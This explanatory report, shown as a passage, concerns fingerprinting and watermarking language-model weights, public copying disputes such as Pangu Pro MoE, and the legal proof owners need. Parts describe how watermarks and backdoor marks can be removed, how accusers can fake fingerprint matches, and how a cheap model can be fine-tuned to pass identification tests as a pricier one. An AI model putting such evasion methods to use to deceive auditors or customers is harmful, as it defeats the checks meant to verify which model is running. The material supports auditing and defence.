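There is also a limit on how well an owner can hide a mark planted through ordinary training examples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) studied the rule that determines which prompts trigger a backdoor. The planter's training process must learn this rule from examples labelled as triggers or non-triggers. Anybody with the weights and an equally large set of labelled examples could repeat the process and learn the rule too. If the rule were too hard to learn, the planter could not have trained it into the model. In experiments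 on four language models with 7 billion to 9 billion weights, no backdoor both worked reliably and resisted reconstruction.

A thief does not normally have those labelled examples and does not get them by copying the weights, so Kaneko's result does not mean that a thief can read a secret trigger from a stolen model. Under that result, the owner's security depends on keeping the examples secret, because the rule cannot be hidden in the model as securely as encryption hides a message.

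### Marks that cost quality to remove

In *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, Christ, Gunn and colleagues (2024) described a mark that affects all of a model's text rather than being hidden in a rare prompt. They tried to prove that a thief with the weights cannot remove it without damaging the model.

The mark changes b, the list of numbers that a model adds to its token scores in the last step before choosing a token. The owner draws a random number for each token from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation ε, then adds this secret list of numbers, Δ, to b. The model becomes slightly more likely to choose tokens whose numbers in Δ are positive and slightly less likely to choose the others.

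To test a suspect model's weights, the owner calculates

score = (b_suspect − b) · Δ

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. If the vocabulary has n tokens, an unaltered copy scores about nε². With n = 100,000 and ε = 0.5, that is 25,000. If b_suspect differed from b by an unrelated random list of the same size as Δ, the score would typically be within about 80 of zero. The owner can also test the text alone, by adding up the secret numbers for all the different tokens in it.

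A thief who knew Δ could subtract it, but one who doesn't has to guess a direction in a space with 100,000 dimensions, where nearly all directions are almost perpendicular to the right one. Christ and colleagues proved that such a thief must therefore change b by about εn/√(log n) to remove the mark, whereas planting it changed b by only about ε√n. With 100,000 tokens, removal takes a change roughly 80 times as large, ignoring constant factors. The researchers treat moving b that far from its original values as a loss of quality.

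The proof assumes that the thief's uncertainty about the original b follows a normal distribution centred on the marked version. For detection from text, it also assumes that the thief changes only b and that the text is varied enough. The researchers argue informally that a thief who removed the mark by changing other weights could learn from the result how to remove it by changing b alone, but leave a proof to future work.

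They tested the mark on OPT-6.7B, an older open model, by adding random noise to b. With ε of at least 0.6 and noise as large as the mark, the owner still detected more than 80% of replies. With ε of 1 and noise twice as large as the mark, the quality score fell to zero out of 100, while detection remained at 50% or more. However, random noise is a crude attack because it uses no information about the original model.

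For many models, a thief has that information. *OpenMarkX* (2025) points out that many open models have no b, so a mark placed there is easy to locate and remove. This does not contradict the theorem, because the proof's main assumption is that the thief is uncertain about the original values, which is false if the thief knows they were all zero.

Training a pattern into the rest of the weights avoids this problem but gives up the proof. In *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023), ordinary fine-tuning erased such a pattern. *OpenMarkX* tries to make the pattern last by training the model to keep it under a simulated weight change that would weaken it. *OpenStamp* (2026) tests a mark of this type against fine-tuning, quantisation and a thief who replaces the output layer with a newly trained one. It notes that after fine-tuning on instructions, a mark can stay strong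 in general text but weaken in the model's replies to instructions, which are mostly what a chatbot's customers see.

### Removal cost as the measure of security

No mark works against a thief who can train an equally good model from new random weights. The thief can throw the stolen weights away, and the new model will have no trace of them. Proving this limit requires no cryptography, and Christ and colleagues accept it by considering only thieves who lack the knowledge to train such a model. A mark can therefore be "unremovable" only in the sense that removing it is about as hard as training a replacement model.

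Suppose an equally good model would cost $500 million to train. A mark that costs $5 million to remove would hardly discourage a thief who could afford it and expected to earn much more, while one that costs $400 million to remove would leave little reason to steal the model. Raising the removal cost above $500 million would add no protection, because the thief would train a new model instead. That limit would be lower if the thief could get an equivalent model more cheaply by distilling the stolen one.

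A thief must also consider how much quality the model would lose if the mark were removed. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) requires that any successful removal make the model unusable. That is a demanding standard, since a thief might accept a model that was 5% worse. Much weaker marks also help owners, because a thief will remove one only if avoiding identification is worth the effort and the lost quality.

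Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, make the thief's resources part of their definition. A party with enough resources to train its own model must be able to pass the owner's test, since otherwise the test would accuse independent developers. A thief with fewer resources must fail it. The researchers proved that every classification task allows at least one of three things:

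- a mark of this kind
- a defence that lets a model's operator detect inputs designed to fool it
- a supply of ordinary-looking inputs that fool every model trainable with given resources.

The theorem does not guarantee that a mark exists for any particular task, and it does not cover models that generate text.

The work needed to remove a mark is hard to measure because experiments can test only known attacks, and somebody may later find an easier one. In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, Wurm (2026) treats removal as the mathematical problem of deciding whether a network of limited size exists that agrees with the marked one on all ordinary inputs but gets at least one secret answer wrong. Software that compares two networks can reject one attempt at removal, but it cannot show that every other attempt would fail. To rely on removal taking some minimum amount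 of work, an owner would need a proof like that of Christ and colleagues, with assumptions that fit the actual model and thief.

### Whether two programs do the same thing

By a different theorem, no algorithm can decide, for every possible pair of programs, whether they compute the same function. This does not rule out identification in particular cases. To see why a universal equivalence checker would be so powerful, suppose a program takes a whole number and prints 1 if the number disproves some unsolved conjecture, and 0 otherwise. The program is equivalent to one that always prints 0 if, and only if, the conjecture is true, so the checker would settle every conjecture of this kind.

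The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but many particular pairs are easy to compare. A few lines of algebra prove that the four-weight networks f and g described earlier are equivalent. Neural networks are simpler than programs in general, because they calculate each output in a fixed number of steps. Wurm lists equivalence between ReLU networks as co-NP-complete, which means an algorithm can always decide it but may take impractically long in the worst case. Proving that two networks differ can be quick, since one input that gives different outputs is enough.

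An investigator rarely needs to decide whether two programs are equivalent, because a fine-tuned copy is not equivalent to its source, and independently written programs can be equivalent. The test that shuffles hidden units, for example, checks for common descent without determining whether the two models compute the same function.

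## Have public identifications of copied models been right, and can a match be faked?

In the best-documented public cases, the evidence supports the outsiders who identified a model's origin, but each case involved published weights. A match can also mislead, because an accuser who chooses the test inputs can make unrelated models look alike, and an online service can train a cheap model to pass as a better one.

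### Miqu and Llama3-V

The Mistral model that leaked in January 2024 appeared on Hugging Face as miqu-1-70b. Mensch said Mistral had made it by retraining Llama 2, so his account can be used to check the result of a weight test. Zhu and colleagues compared the leaked weights with those of Llama 2 70B, using their test that pairs up hidden units, and got a p-value below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸. Two other models of the same size, Llama 3.1 70B and Palmyra-Fin-70B-32K, had p-values of 0.571 and 0.539 against Llama 2, as expected for independent models.

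The test correctly identified Meta's Llama 2 as an ancestor of the file, but it did not show that the file belonged to Mistral. Anyone could have downloaded Llama 2 and trained it further, and the result would have matched just as well. An investigator would have needed Mistral's own copy to show that the file was Mistral's. Mistral itself confirmed the leak.

The evidence against Llama3-V, a model that could read images as well as text, came from its answers. In June 2024 a user complained on the GitHub page of MiniCPM, a family of Chinese models, that the Llama3-V project had taken its work from MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. Zhang (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Instant Review*, an early version of the MDIR paper, writes that the test used rare ancient Chinese inscriptions as prompts and their modern equivalents as the expected replies. According to Nasery and colleagues, Llama3-V was derived from another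 model without proper credit, and its developers withdrew it after public scrutiny.

Zhang compares the inscriptions to random strings that a developer might plant during training. A model that has never seen such a string has a 1 in 16 chance of guessing each hexadecimal digit, so it would guess all eight digits correctly about once in 4.3 billion attempts. The chance of an accidental match is harder to calculate for the inscriptions, because another developer could have trained on the same scholarly material. Shared misreadings would be better evidence of copying than shared correct readings, as with shared mistakes in source code. The model's withdrawal also supports the accusation, although a developer might withdraw a model just to end a controversy.

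### Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE

The most disputed case concerns Pangu Pro MoE, which Huawei released in 2025. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. Yoon and colleagues claimed that Huawei had built it from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B and trained it further, contrary to Huawei's technical report. Their evidence was how the spread of the attention weights varied from layer to layer. The correlations between the two models' patterns were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973 for the four attention matrices, an average of 0.927.

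The feed-forward weights also had very similar patterns, while those of Qwen2.5-14B and another Qwen model, Qwen2-57B-A14B, differed substantially. The researchers also checked a known conversion of this kind, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, which Alibaba had made by turning an ordinary model with 1.8 billion weights into a mixture-of-experts model. The attention pattern had largely survived.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation in July 2025. It said that it had not made Pangu Pro MoE by further training another company's model, that the architecture contained important innovations, and that its team had followed the licences of the open-source code it used. Only the first statement directly contradicts the claim about the weights, because a developer can put copied weights into a new architecture and still comply with every software licence.

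The original analysis warranted caution because two smooth curves can easily have a high correlation. The sequences 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 have a correlation of 0.98 because both rise. Neighbouring layers also often have similar spreads, so a 48-layer model provides far fewer than 48 independent pieces of evidence.

The researchers did not report a false positive rate either. They compared 12 models, which form 66 pairs. Even if the other 65 pairs were all unrelated and none scored as high as Pangu and Qwen, the actual false positive rate could be about 4.6% (3/65, a standard approximation for the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). It could be even higher, because many of the pairs involve the same few models.

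The paper also has signs of carelessness. It gives Pangu's training length as 13 trillion tokens in one place and 15 trillion in another. Three of its references, supposedly to papers from different months, have serial numbers ending in 1234, 1235 and 1236, which look like placeholders. It also accuses Pangu's main contributors of probably knowing about the misconduct, which no measurement of weights could show. These problems don't change the correlations, which anyone can recalculate because both models are public.

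Zhang's separate analysis is much stronger evidence. Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B have different vocabularies, but 101,486 tokens appear in both, about two-thirds of each. Zhang's comparison of those tokens' embeddings gave a trace of 3,862, where a perfect match would have scored 5,120, the number of coordinates. The formula for MDIR's p-value then gives

p ≈ 5120! × e^(−3862²/2) ≈ 10^16,770 × 10^(−3,238,761)

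or about 10^(−3,222,000). The factorial hardly affects the result. The attention layers and feed-forward layers also matched. Zhang warns that p-values for feed-forward layers are less accurate, because independently trained models may develop similar hidden units, but the embeddings alone would have been enough.

The estimated rotation was nearly a permutation, with each coordinate of one model matching one coordinate of the other. If the coordinates were in a different order, somebody probably rearranged them, since further training would not be expected to reorder them. Zhang classes the case as "comprehensive obfuscation".

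The p-value accounts only for a chance match, not for a programming error or a mix-up of files, either of which is far more likely than one in 10^3,222,000. A repetition by another group would therefore add more confidence than a smaller p-value. Zhang relies on release dates to decide which model came first. Qwen2.5-14B came out about nine months before Pangu Pro MoE. The two could instead share an unpublished ancestor, but that would still contradict Huawei's denial unless the ancestor was Huawei's own.

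The evidence therefore strongly supports the accusers' claim that Huawei's weights came from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. It does not show theft in the ordinary sense, because Alibaba had published that model for others to use. The complaint is that Huawei did not acknowledge using it. Zhang's test found no significant relationship between the weights of DeepSeek-V3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, even though their architectures are similar.

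### Undisclosed base models and unseen thefts

A developer may also leave a model's origin out of its launch announcement. Anysphere did this in 2026 with a Cursor model it had based on one of Moonshot's published models. Cursor's customers could query the new model but not read its weights, and Anysphere's admission settled the question of its origin.

We can learn little from these cases about how often investigators would catch a thief who tried to hide. If thieves stole 100 models, published five under new names and ran the other 95 privately, investigators might identify four of the five and none of the rest. The public would then hear of four successes and no failures, even though investigators had identified only 4% of the stolen models.

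The known cases were also easier to identify than they might have been. Llama3-V kept an unusual ability that revealed the copying. Whoever uploaded Miqu left its hidden units in Llama 2's order, and Zhu and colleagues' test would probably have missed a shuffled copy. Pangu Pro MoE may be a case of failed disguise, but the investigators had its weights.

Wrong suspicions are also missing from the record. People who compare two models and find no link have little reason to announce it, and an accuser who turns out to be wrong may quietly delete the claim. A handful of confirmed cases therefore cannot show how often public accusations are false.

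### Resemblance without copying

Independently trained models can behave alike because their developers used similar data and methods. When Zhu and colleagues compared next-token predictions, the original Llama, which was trained separately, was closer to Llama 2 than any of four Llama 2 derivatives were. An investigator who relied on those predictions would have wrongly identified the original Llama as the most likely copy.

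This mistake did not occur with the researchers' weight tests. For the two models they had trained on the same data from different random starts, the three tests with exact p-values gave 12 results between 0.06 and 0.93, so none would have counted as a match even at the lenient 5% threshold.

Nasery and colleagues point out that many methods train a classifier to choose among a fixed set of models. The version of LLMmap in one 2026 trial had 52 to choose from. Query tests of this kind always name the listed model that the suspect most resembles, even if the suspect is a new model from an unlisted developer. An investigator therefore needs to know how strongly the suspect resembles that model compared with how strongly unrelated models do.

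A test that allows many comparisons can also produce errors. REEF, which compares the internal activity of two models, can compare any layer of one with any layer of the other. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and Qwen2.5-7B has 28, so there are 896 possible scores. The two models are unrelated, but Zhang found scores above 0.8 for some early layers. With Qwen3-8B, another unrelated model, some pairs of layers scored above 0.9. An accuser who reported only the highest score could make either pair of models look like copies.

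### Evidence chosen by the accuser

The choice of test inputs can matter as much as the choice of layer. Zhang and colleagues, who developed SELF, used REEF to compare Llama 2 7B with seven unrelated models on five public datasets. They kept the layer and the number of examples the same and changed only the text:

| Test text | Scores of the seven unrelated models | Models above REEF's threshold of 0.5 |
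|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.19–0.24 | 0 |
| ConfAIde | 0.23–0.27 | 0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.43–0.52 | 2 |
| ToxiGen | 0.47–0.64 | 6 |
| SST2 | 0.59–0.68 | 7 |

REEF correctly classed every model as unrelated on the first dataset and wrongly flagged every one as a copy on the last. An accuser could therefore get a match by trying several datasets and reporting the most favourable result. Anyone could easily expose this by running the same text through a few other models. If unrelated models score between 0.59 and 0.68 on SST2, a score of 0.65 doesn't distinguish the suspect from them.

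Inputs designed for one particular pair of models are more dangerous. HuRef relies on a sample of tokens, which an accuser may be able to choose. By choosing the tokens, the researchers raised HuRef's similarity score for Llama 2 7B and the unrelated Qwen1.5-7B from 28% to 95% without altering either model. HuRef can also turn fingerprints into pictures so that people can compare models by eye, and the pictures for these two models went from clearly different to similar. Running the same tokens through other models might not reveal the deception, because those models could still get low scores.

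SELF uses only the weights, so an accuser has no inputs to choose. The researchers also tried to give a copy of Llama 2 7B a false identity by training it to resemble Qwen2.5-7B, but the copy remained at a distance of about 53 from Qwen and only about 6 from Llama 2.

Query tests have a related weakness. In earlier work on ownership tests, mainly for image classifiers, Jian Liu and colleagues showed that a dishonest accuser could choose inputs that made independent models appear stolen. Their false claims succeeded against every scheme of the common type they studied and against Amazon's Rekognition, a commercial image-recognition service. The inputs worked because different models often make the same mistake on a specially altered image. Zhang and colleagues note that requiring a particular wrong answer makes false claims harder but not impossible.

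The simplest false claim needs no special inputs. A dishonest accuser could download another developer's published model, claim it as their own earlier work, and accuse that developer of copying it. A weight test would correctly find a match, so the developer would have to prove in some other way that their model came first.

### Services that imitate another model

A match can also be false because the suspect's operator wants one. An online service might advertise an expensive model but run a cheaper one trained to pass identification tests. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, tried this with three families of open models and three query tests: LLMmap, model equality testing, and LLM-idio, a classifier that learns the difference between two models' writing styles. The table gives the percentage of tests in which the smaller model passed as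 the larger one, before and after training:

| Model actually running → model imitated | LLMmap | LLM-idio | Model equality testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B → Gemma 7B | 12 → 95 | 7.2 → 58.5 | 6.7 → 23.3 |
| Qwen2 1.5B → Qwen2 7B | 4 → 76 | 7.4 → 71.3 | 33.3 → 40.0 |
| Phi-3 Mini → Phi-3 Medium | 6 → 80 | 28.8 → 64.0 | 43.3 → 60.0 |
| Gemma 2B → Qwen2 7B | 0 → 0 | 0.7 → 95.2 | 0 → 33.3 |
| Qwen2 1.5B → Gemma 7B | 0 → 6 | 1.1 → 96.7 | 0 → 6.7 |

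The trained Gemma 2B passed LLMmap slightly more often than the real Gemma 7B, which passed 92% of the time. Imitating a model from another family was nearly impossible on LLMmap but very easy on LLM-idio, possibly because families differ in obvious features of style, which a classifier relies on and a small model can copy. Some passes had little to do with imitation, since the unaltered Phi-3 Mini already passed as Phi-3 Medium in 43.3% of the equality tests.

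The researchers' mathematics helps explain why a limited imitation can succeed. They consider one matrix W in the larger model and its counterpart W′ in the smaller one, with difference R = W − W′. Cheap fine-tuning can correct this difference in only a limited number of independent directions, r. If the larger matrix differs in too many directions, some error must remain. But the auditor may see the outputs only through a matrix C that itself keeps few directions. The smallest achievable worst-case error that the auditor can see is

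σᵣ₊₁(CᵀR)

which is the (r + 1)th largest singular value of CᵀR. If C keeps no more than r directions, this is zero, so the auditor sees no difference at all. The result covers a single matrix and a simplified auditor, and does not prove that a small model can fool any particular test.

The imitators did not gain the larger models' abilities. After training, Gemma 2B answered 8.7% of school maths problems correctly, compared with 49.6% for the real Gemma 7B, so an investigator could expose it by asking difficult questions. This would be harder if the imitator were about as capable as the model it copied. The experiments covered only models with up to 14 billion weights.

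Using several tests also makes a match harder to fake. When the researchers trained Gemma 2B to pass three tests, it passed LLMmap 86% of the time, LLM-idio 54.8% and equality testing 16.7%. If the results were independent, it would pass all three about 8% of the time, compared with about 91% for the genuine Gemma 7B. The trained Phi-3 Mini would pass all three about 21% of the time, so the benefit depends on the model.

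An imitation model could cause a false alarm for an owner looking for a stolen model, because it may match the owner's model in a query test even though nobody took the weights. A thief might also train a stolen model to pass as a legitimate open one, though the researchers did not test this. Access to the weights would probably resolve either case, because fine-tuning that uses little compute leaves most of a model's original structure in place.

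### Safeguards against false claims

An owner can make an accusation more credible by committing to the evidence before the suspect model exists. The owner puts the secret prompts and expected replies in a file, adds a long random number, and publishes the file's hash. The hash does not reveal the file's contents, and the random number prevents others from guessing the contents and using the hash to check. When the owner discloses the file, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the contents have not changed. The file should state how many questions the owner will ask and how many matches will count as proof, so that the owner cannot adjust these afterwards.

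An accuser could cheat by committing to many files and disclosing only the one that happens to match. A set of Chain & Hash questions has roughly a 1 in 22,000 chance of matching an independent model, so an accuser who had committed to 22,000 sets would have about a 63% chance of at least one match. A public register showing how many commitments each owner had made would help.

An accuser who commits to test prompts before the suspect model appears might still get a false match by choosing prompts that fool many models at once. The examiner therefore needs to try the same prompts on independent models too, preferably ones the accuser did not know would be tested.

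Trusted timestamps can help show who had a model first. A timestamping service signs a hash of a file together with the date, which proves that the file existed by then. An owner can timestamp both the finished weights and versions saved during training. A thief who copied only the finished model would not have the earlier versions. But a timestamp does not show who trained a model, and a thief could timestamp a stolen file before the owner does.

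Exact p-values limit honest mistakes. Under Zhu and colleagues' assumptions, an owner who treats p-values of one in a million or less as a match will wrongly match an independent model no more than once in a million comparisons. This does not protect a developer from an accuser who altered their own model after seeing the developer's. A hash of the accuser's weights, timestamped before the developer's model was released, would rule out that kind of tampering.

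It is safer for a neutral examiner to make the remaining choices. Zhang and colleagues propose giving a trusted third party temporary access to the weights of both models. The examiner could choose the inputs, set the threshold in advance, and mix the suspect with unrelated models under neutral labels. With 19 other models of similar size and design, the test would have a 1 in 20 chance of picking out the suspect by luck. Picking it out would therefore be too weak to prove copying alone, but it would be a useful check on a much smaller p-value calculated from theory. The suspect's operator would have to hand over the weights, which a thief is unlikely to do voluntarily.

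## What must an owner prove in court?

A court can order the operator of a suspect model to hand over its weights, but the owner first needs a legal claim. A match between the two models supports only part of that claim. The owner must also show a legal right in the weights and wrongful conduct by the defendant.

### The available claims

An owner in the United States has four main claims and can bring several of them together:

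| Claim | What the owner must show | Main difficulty with stolen weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secret | The weights had value because they were secret, the owner took reasonable steps to protect them, and the defendant wrongfully acquired, disclosed or used them | Connecting the defendant with the wrongdoing |
| Copyright | The owner has a valid copyright, and the defendant copied protected expression | Weights may have no human author |
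| Contract | The defendant agreed to certain terms and broke them, causing a loss | Most thieves never agreed to anything |
| Computer misuse | The defendant got into a computer, or part of one, without authorisation | An insider may have had permission to open the files |

Trade-secret law fits weights best. They are expensive to produce, they are worth more because rivals lack them, and a company that sells only its model's replies never has to disclose them. The owner can also identify the secret exactly by giving the court a hash of the file, whereas a company whose secret is a general method often struggles to define it.

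The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act requires owners to take reasonable, not perfect, security measures. A defendant could still cite unfavourable security assessments, such as those of OpenAI and Anthropic reported in December 2026, to argue that such valuable weights needed stronger protection.

An owner who publishes weights loses trade secret protection for them. Alibaba, for example, could not have brought a trade secret claim against Huawei over Qwen2.5-14B, which anyone could download. A thief who publishes stolen weights remains liable, but the owner may have no claim against strangers who download them without reason to suspect theft. A company that innocently bought a stolen model from a supplier is in a similar position until it learns where the model came from. The owner could inform the company by sending a letter with convincing test results.

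The other claims have larger gaps. A confidentiality agreement binds the employee or business partner who signed it, but not anyone they pass the weights to. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers an outsider who breaks in, but the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that it does not cover people who misuse information they had permission to access. It therefore may not cover an engineer who copies weights they used for their job.

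### Copyright in numbers that nobody wrote

A copyright claim would be a valuable addition because the owner would not need to prove that the weights were secret or that the defendant knew about the theft. But US copyright law requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), which concerned a computer-generated picture. Weights may not qualify because an algorithm sets them, even though people write the training code and choose the data.

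It is unsettled whether copyright protects model weights. An owner could argue that copyright protects compiled programs, even though a compiler produces the instructions. A defendant would answer that a compiler translates something a programmer wrote, while weights do not translate any human text. Function-preserving changes show that countless sets of weights compute the same function, so the owner could argue that the function did not dictate the particular numbers in its weights. The defendant could reply that a random start and a training algorithm produced those numbers, with hardly any human creative choice.

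Copyright clearly protects source code written by people, but it protects only the code's expression. If an AI model rewrites stolen code so thoroughly that none of the expression survives, a copyright claim may fail. A trade-secret claim could still succeed, because trade-secret law covers the use of secret information in any form.

### Independent development and reverse engineering

Trade-secret law protects owners from wrongful taking but, unlike a patent, does not give them a monopoly. The federal act's definition of "improper means" therefore excludes developing a secret independently and reverse engineering a lawfully obtained product. Independent creation is also a defence to a copyright claim.

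A weight match is unusually good evidence against a claim of independent development. Developers who start from different random weights do not normally end up with matching ones, whereas chemists working separately can find the same formula. A developer who trained the model independently should also have records, such as versions saved during training.

Reverse engineering is an unlikely explanation for having another company's weights, because studying a chatbot's replies does not ordinarily reveal the billions of numbers that make up its weights. It is a much stronger defence to a claim of distillation, which involves training a model on a chatbot's replies to copy the chatbot's abilities.

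### A match and the standard of proof

Owners seldom have a witness to copying. In copyright cases, courts let them prove it indirectly by showing that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are similar in ways that suggest copying. Owners often argue trade-secret cases this way too. A fingerprint is evidence of similarity, and download records or a former employee's testimony can be evidence of access. An owner with stronger evidence of one can rely less on the other.

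In a US civil case, the owner normally must show that the claim is more likely true than not, while a criminal prosecutor must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. Neither standard corresponds directly to a p-value.

Suppose a test gives a suspect model a p-value of 0.001. An expert who told the jury that there was therefore a 99.9% chance of copying would commit what statisticians call the prosecutor's fallacy. The p-value assumes that the models are independent, while the jury wants to know how likely that is. The answer depends on the other evidence as well:

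odds after the test = odds before × (share of derivatives that score this high / share of independent models that do)

If 90% of derivatives score this high, the fraction is 0.9/0.001 = 900. Suppose that one of 2,000 companies has the stolen model and no other evidence points to the defendant. The test then raises the odds that the defendant has it from 1 to 1,999 to 900 to 1,999. That is a probability of about 31%, so the owner should lose. If download records had already put the probability of copying at 50%, the same test would raise it to 99.9%.

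Even then, the match may come from a licensed copy or a shared public ancestor.

### Getting a fingerprint test admitted

Before a jury hears an expert, a federal judge must decide whether the expert's method is reliable enough. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested asking whether anyone has tested the method, whether other experts have reviewed it, what its error rate is, whether standards govern its use, and whether the relevant field accepts it. Since December 2023, the federal rule has explicitly required the party offering the expert to show that the testimony is more likely than not reliable.

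Fingerprints do well on some of these points. Researchers have tested many of them on public models, and some have passed peer review. They are weaker on standards, because each method has its own threshold, and SELF set its threshold after seeing the scores that the threshold had to separate.

Error rates differ greatly between methods. An expert can calculate the false positive rate of Zhu and colleagues' shuffling test, but has to estimate their matching test's rate from trials, which covered only 15 pairs of independent model families. None of those pairs produced a false alarm, but if each counts as one trial, the false positive rate could still be as high as 18%, at 95% confidence. The real rate is probably much lower, because the gap between related and unrelated models was so wide, but an opposing lawyer would certainly raise the 18% figure.

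When a p-value is very small, mistakes and forged matches are a greater concern than chance. A judge would have more reason to trust the result if a second expert, chosen by the court or the defendant, repeated the test on files obtained directly from each side.

### Evidence about disguised training data

Courts may face a related problem when an owner says that a rival trained a model on particular texts. Membership inference tries to detect this from the model's behaviour, usually by checking whether the model predicts a text better than it would if it had not been trained on it. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (Ertan, Böge and colleagues, 2026) examines whether such evidence would hold up if the accused developer had reworded the texts before training.

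They imagine a dispute with three parties. A prosecutor presents a text and has query access to the model, the accused may have disguised the training data, and a judge who cannot see that data must choose a threshold for the test. Let A(x) be the test's score for text x, and T(x) a reworded version with the same meaning. The researchers call the test robust if, for every such rewording,

|A(x) − A(T(x))| < ε

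where ε is a small number. With a threshold of 0.6 and ε = 0.05, a text that scored 0.7 would still score above 0.65 after rewording, so the judge would reach the same decision.

To see how existing tests compare with this ideal, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on five collections of text and tried to recognise the training texts. They then repeated the experiment with reworded versions of the same material. These are the averages for fine-tuning with LoRA, where a false positive means a text that was not in the training data:

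| Training text | AUC, average of eight tests | AUC, best test | Texts caught by best test at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.68 | 0.88 | 17% |
| Reworded | 0.58 | 0.71 | 6% |
| Reworded, with names, numbers and dates removed | 0.53 | 0.60 | 2% |

The disguise did not make the training less useful. Models fine-tuned on the reworded text scored an average of 52.8 on 325 questions graded by other language models, compared with 49.5 for models fine-tuned on the original text. Even without any disguise, the best test missed 83% of the texts.

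When the researchers updated all the model's weights instead of using LoRA, the tests kept an AUC of 0.7 to 0.8 despite the rewording. Ertan and colleagues argue that these results are still too unstable for a court, because rewording shifts the scores and no fixed threshold is reliable. They conclude that membership inference is not enough on its own.

The researchers' requirement is stricter than US evidence law, which does not exclude a test merely because an opponent could evade it. Rewording mainly makes the tests miss texts that the developer did use. A positive result could still be informative if the false positive rate were known, although they cite evidence that a threshold chosen for one kind of text may fail on another.

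The experiment also has limited relevance to stolen weights. Someone who takes a finished model cannot reword the data it was trained on, so this disguise cannot be used against Kuditipudi and colleagues' test of training order. The findings apply more closely to distillation, because a distiller can reword a teacher's replies before training on them.

Courts have so far had easier evidence to work with. Ertan and colleagues point out that the court in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a 2025 case about training on books, relied entirely on documents and the company's admissions and did not consider any technical analysis of the model's behaviour.

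### Proof from logs, people and models

The criminal case *United States v. Linwei Ding* also depended on records of the defendant's actions. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California reports in *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* that Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The documents described Google's AI chips and the software that coordinates thousands of them, not model weights. In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, Ding downloaded them to a personal computer.

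Ding's statements were evidence of his purpose. While still working at Google, he founded a company in China and told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage.

The judge, Vince Chhabria, later threw out the espionage convictions because he found insufficient evidence that Ding intended or knew the conduct would benefit China's government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft convictions stood, although the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported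 in October that Ding is appealing.

Prosecutors did not have to find a copy of Google's system running in China. An owner with equally clear records of someone taking weights could prove the theft without testing a suspect model. The owner would need a fingerprint to show that a particular company was now using the weights.

Elon Musk's company xAI failed to make such a connection when it sued OpenAI in September 2025. It claimed that former employees had taken source code and other secrets when they left for OpenAI. According to Engadget's *xAI's trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI has been dismissed*, two of them allegedly stole code while talking to an OpenAI recruiter, but xAI did not say that the recruiter had told them to. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit on 24 February 2026. NC Lawyers Weekly (2026) quotes her finding that xAI had alleged no facts showing that OpenAI induced the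 thefts or that the employees used stolen secrets once they worked there.

Lin allowed xAI to file a new complaint, which centred on Xuechen Li, a senior engineer whom xAI had also sued separately (Konduparty, 2026). Lin dismissed that complaint in June and did not permit another. She reasoned in part that asking a new employee to discuss past work is not the same as encouraging theft (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*, 2026). The allegations against OpenAI were about people's conduct, and the case ended before any evidence was tested at trial.

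In the Chinese case *Douyin v. Yiruike*, by contrast, the evidence came from comparing the two companies' models. Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, had trained a model that turns users' photos and videos into cartoon characters in real time. Yiruike later offered a similar effect in its B612 app. According to National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Models Can Be Protected with the Anti-Unfair Competition Law* (2025), the Beijing Intellectual Property Court found that the models were largely identical in architecture and in the data of their convolutional layers, which detect patterns in images. Yiruike did not submit evidence of substantial differences.

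On 31 March 2025 the court upheld a judgment against Yiruike for unfair competition, but held that copyright law did not protect the model. The court based its ruling on Douyin's investment, its commercial advantage, and Yiruike's direct use of the model's structure and weights without permission. Douyin therefore obtained a remedy without the court finding that the weights had a human author.

The ruling may influence other Chinese courts. That September, China's Supreme People's Court published typical cases to encourage consistent decisions, and these covered AI model weights, according to National Law Review's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025* (2025). The case is less helpful to the owner of a stolen chatbot, because comparing the models requires access to the suspect's weights. Phone apps often contain the models they run, but a chatbot's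 weights usually stay on its operator's servers.

### Court-ordered access to the suspect's weights

US lawsuits include a stage called discovery, in which each side can demand relevant documents and data from the other and ask to inspect, test or sample them. An owner who could at first only query the suspect model can get access to its weights this way. The judge can limit the inspection to protect the defendant, for example by having outside experts run agreed tests on a computer with no internet connection.

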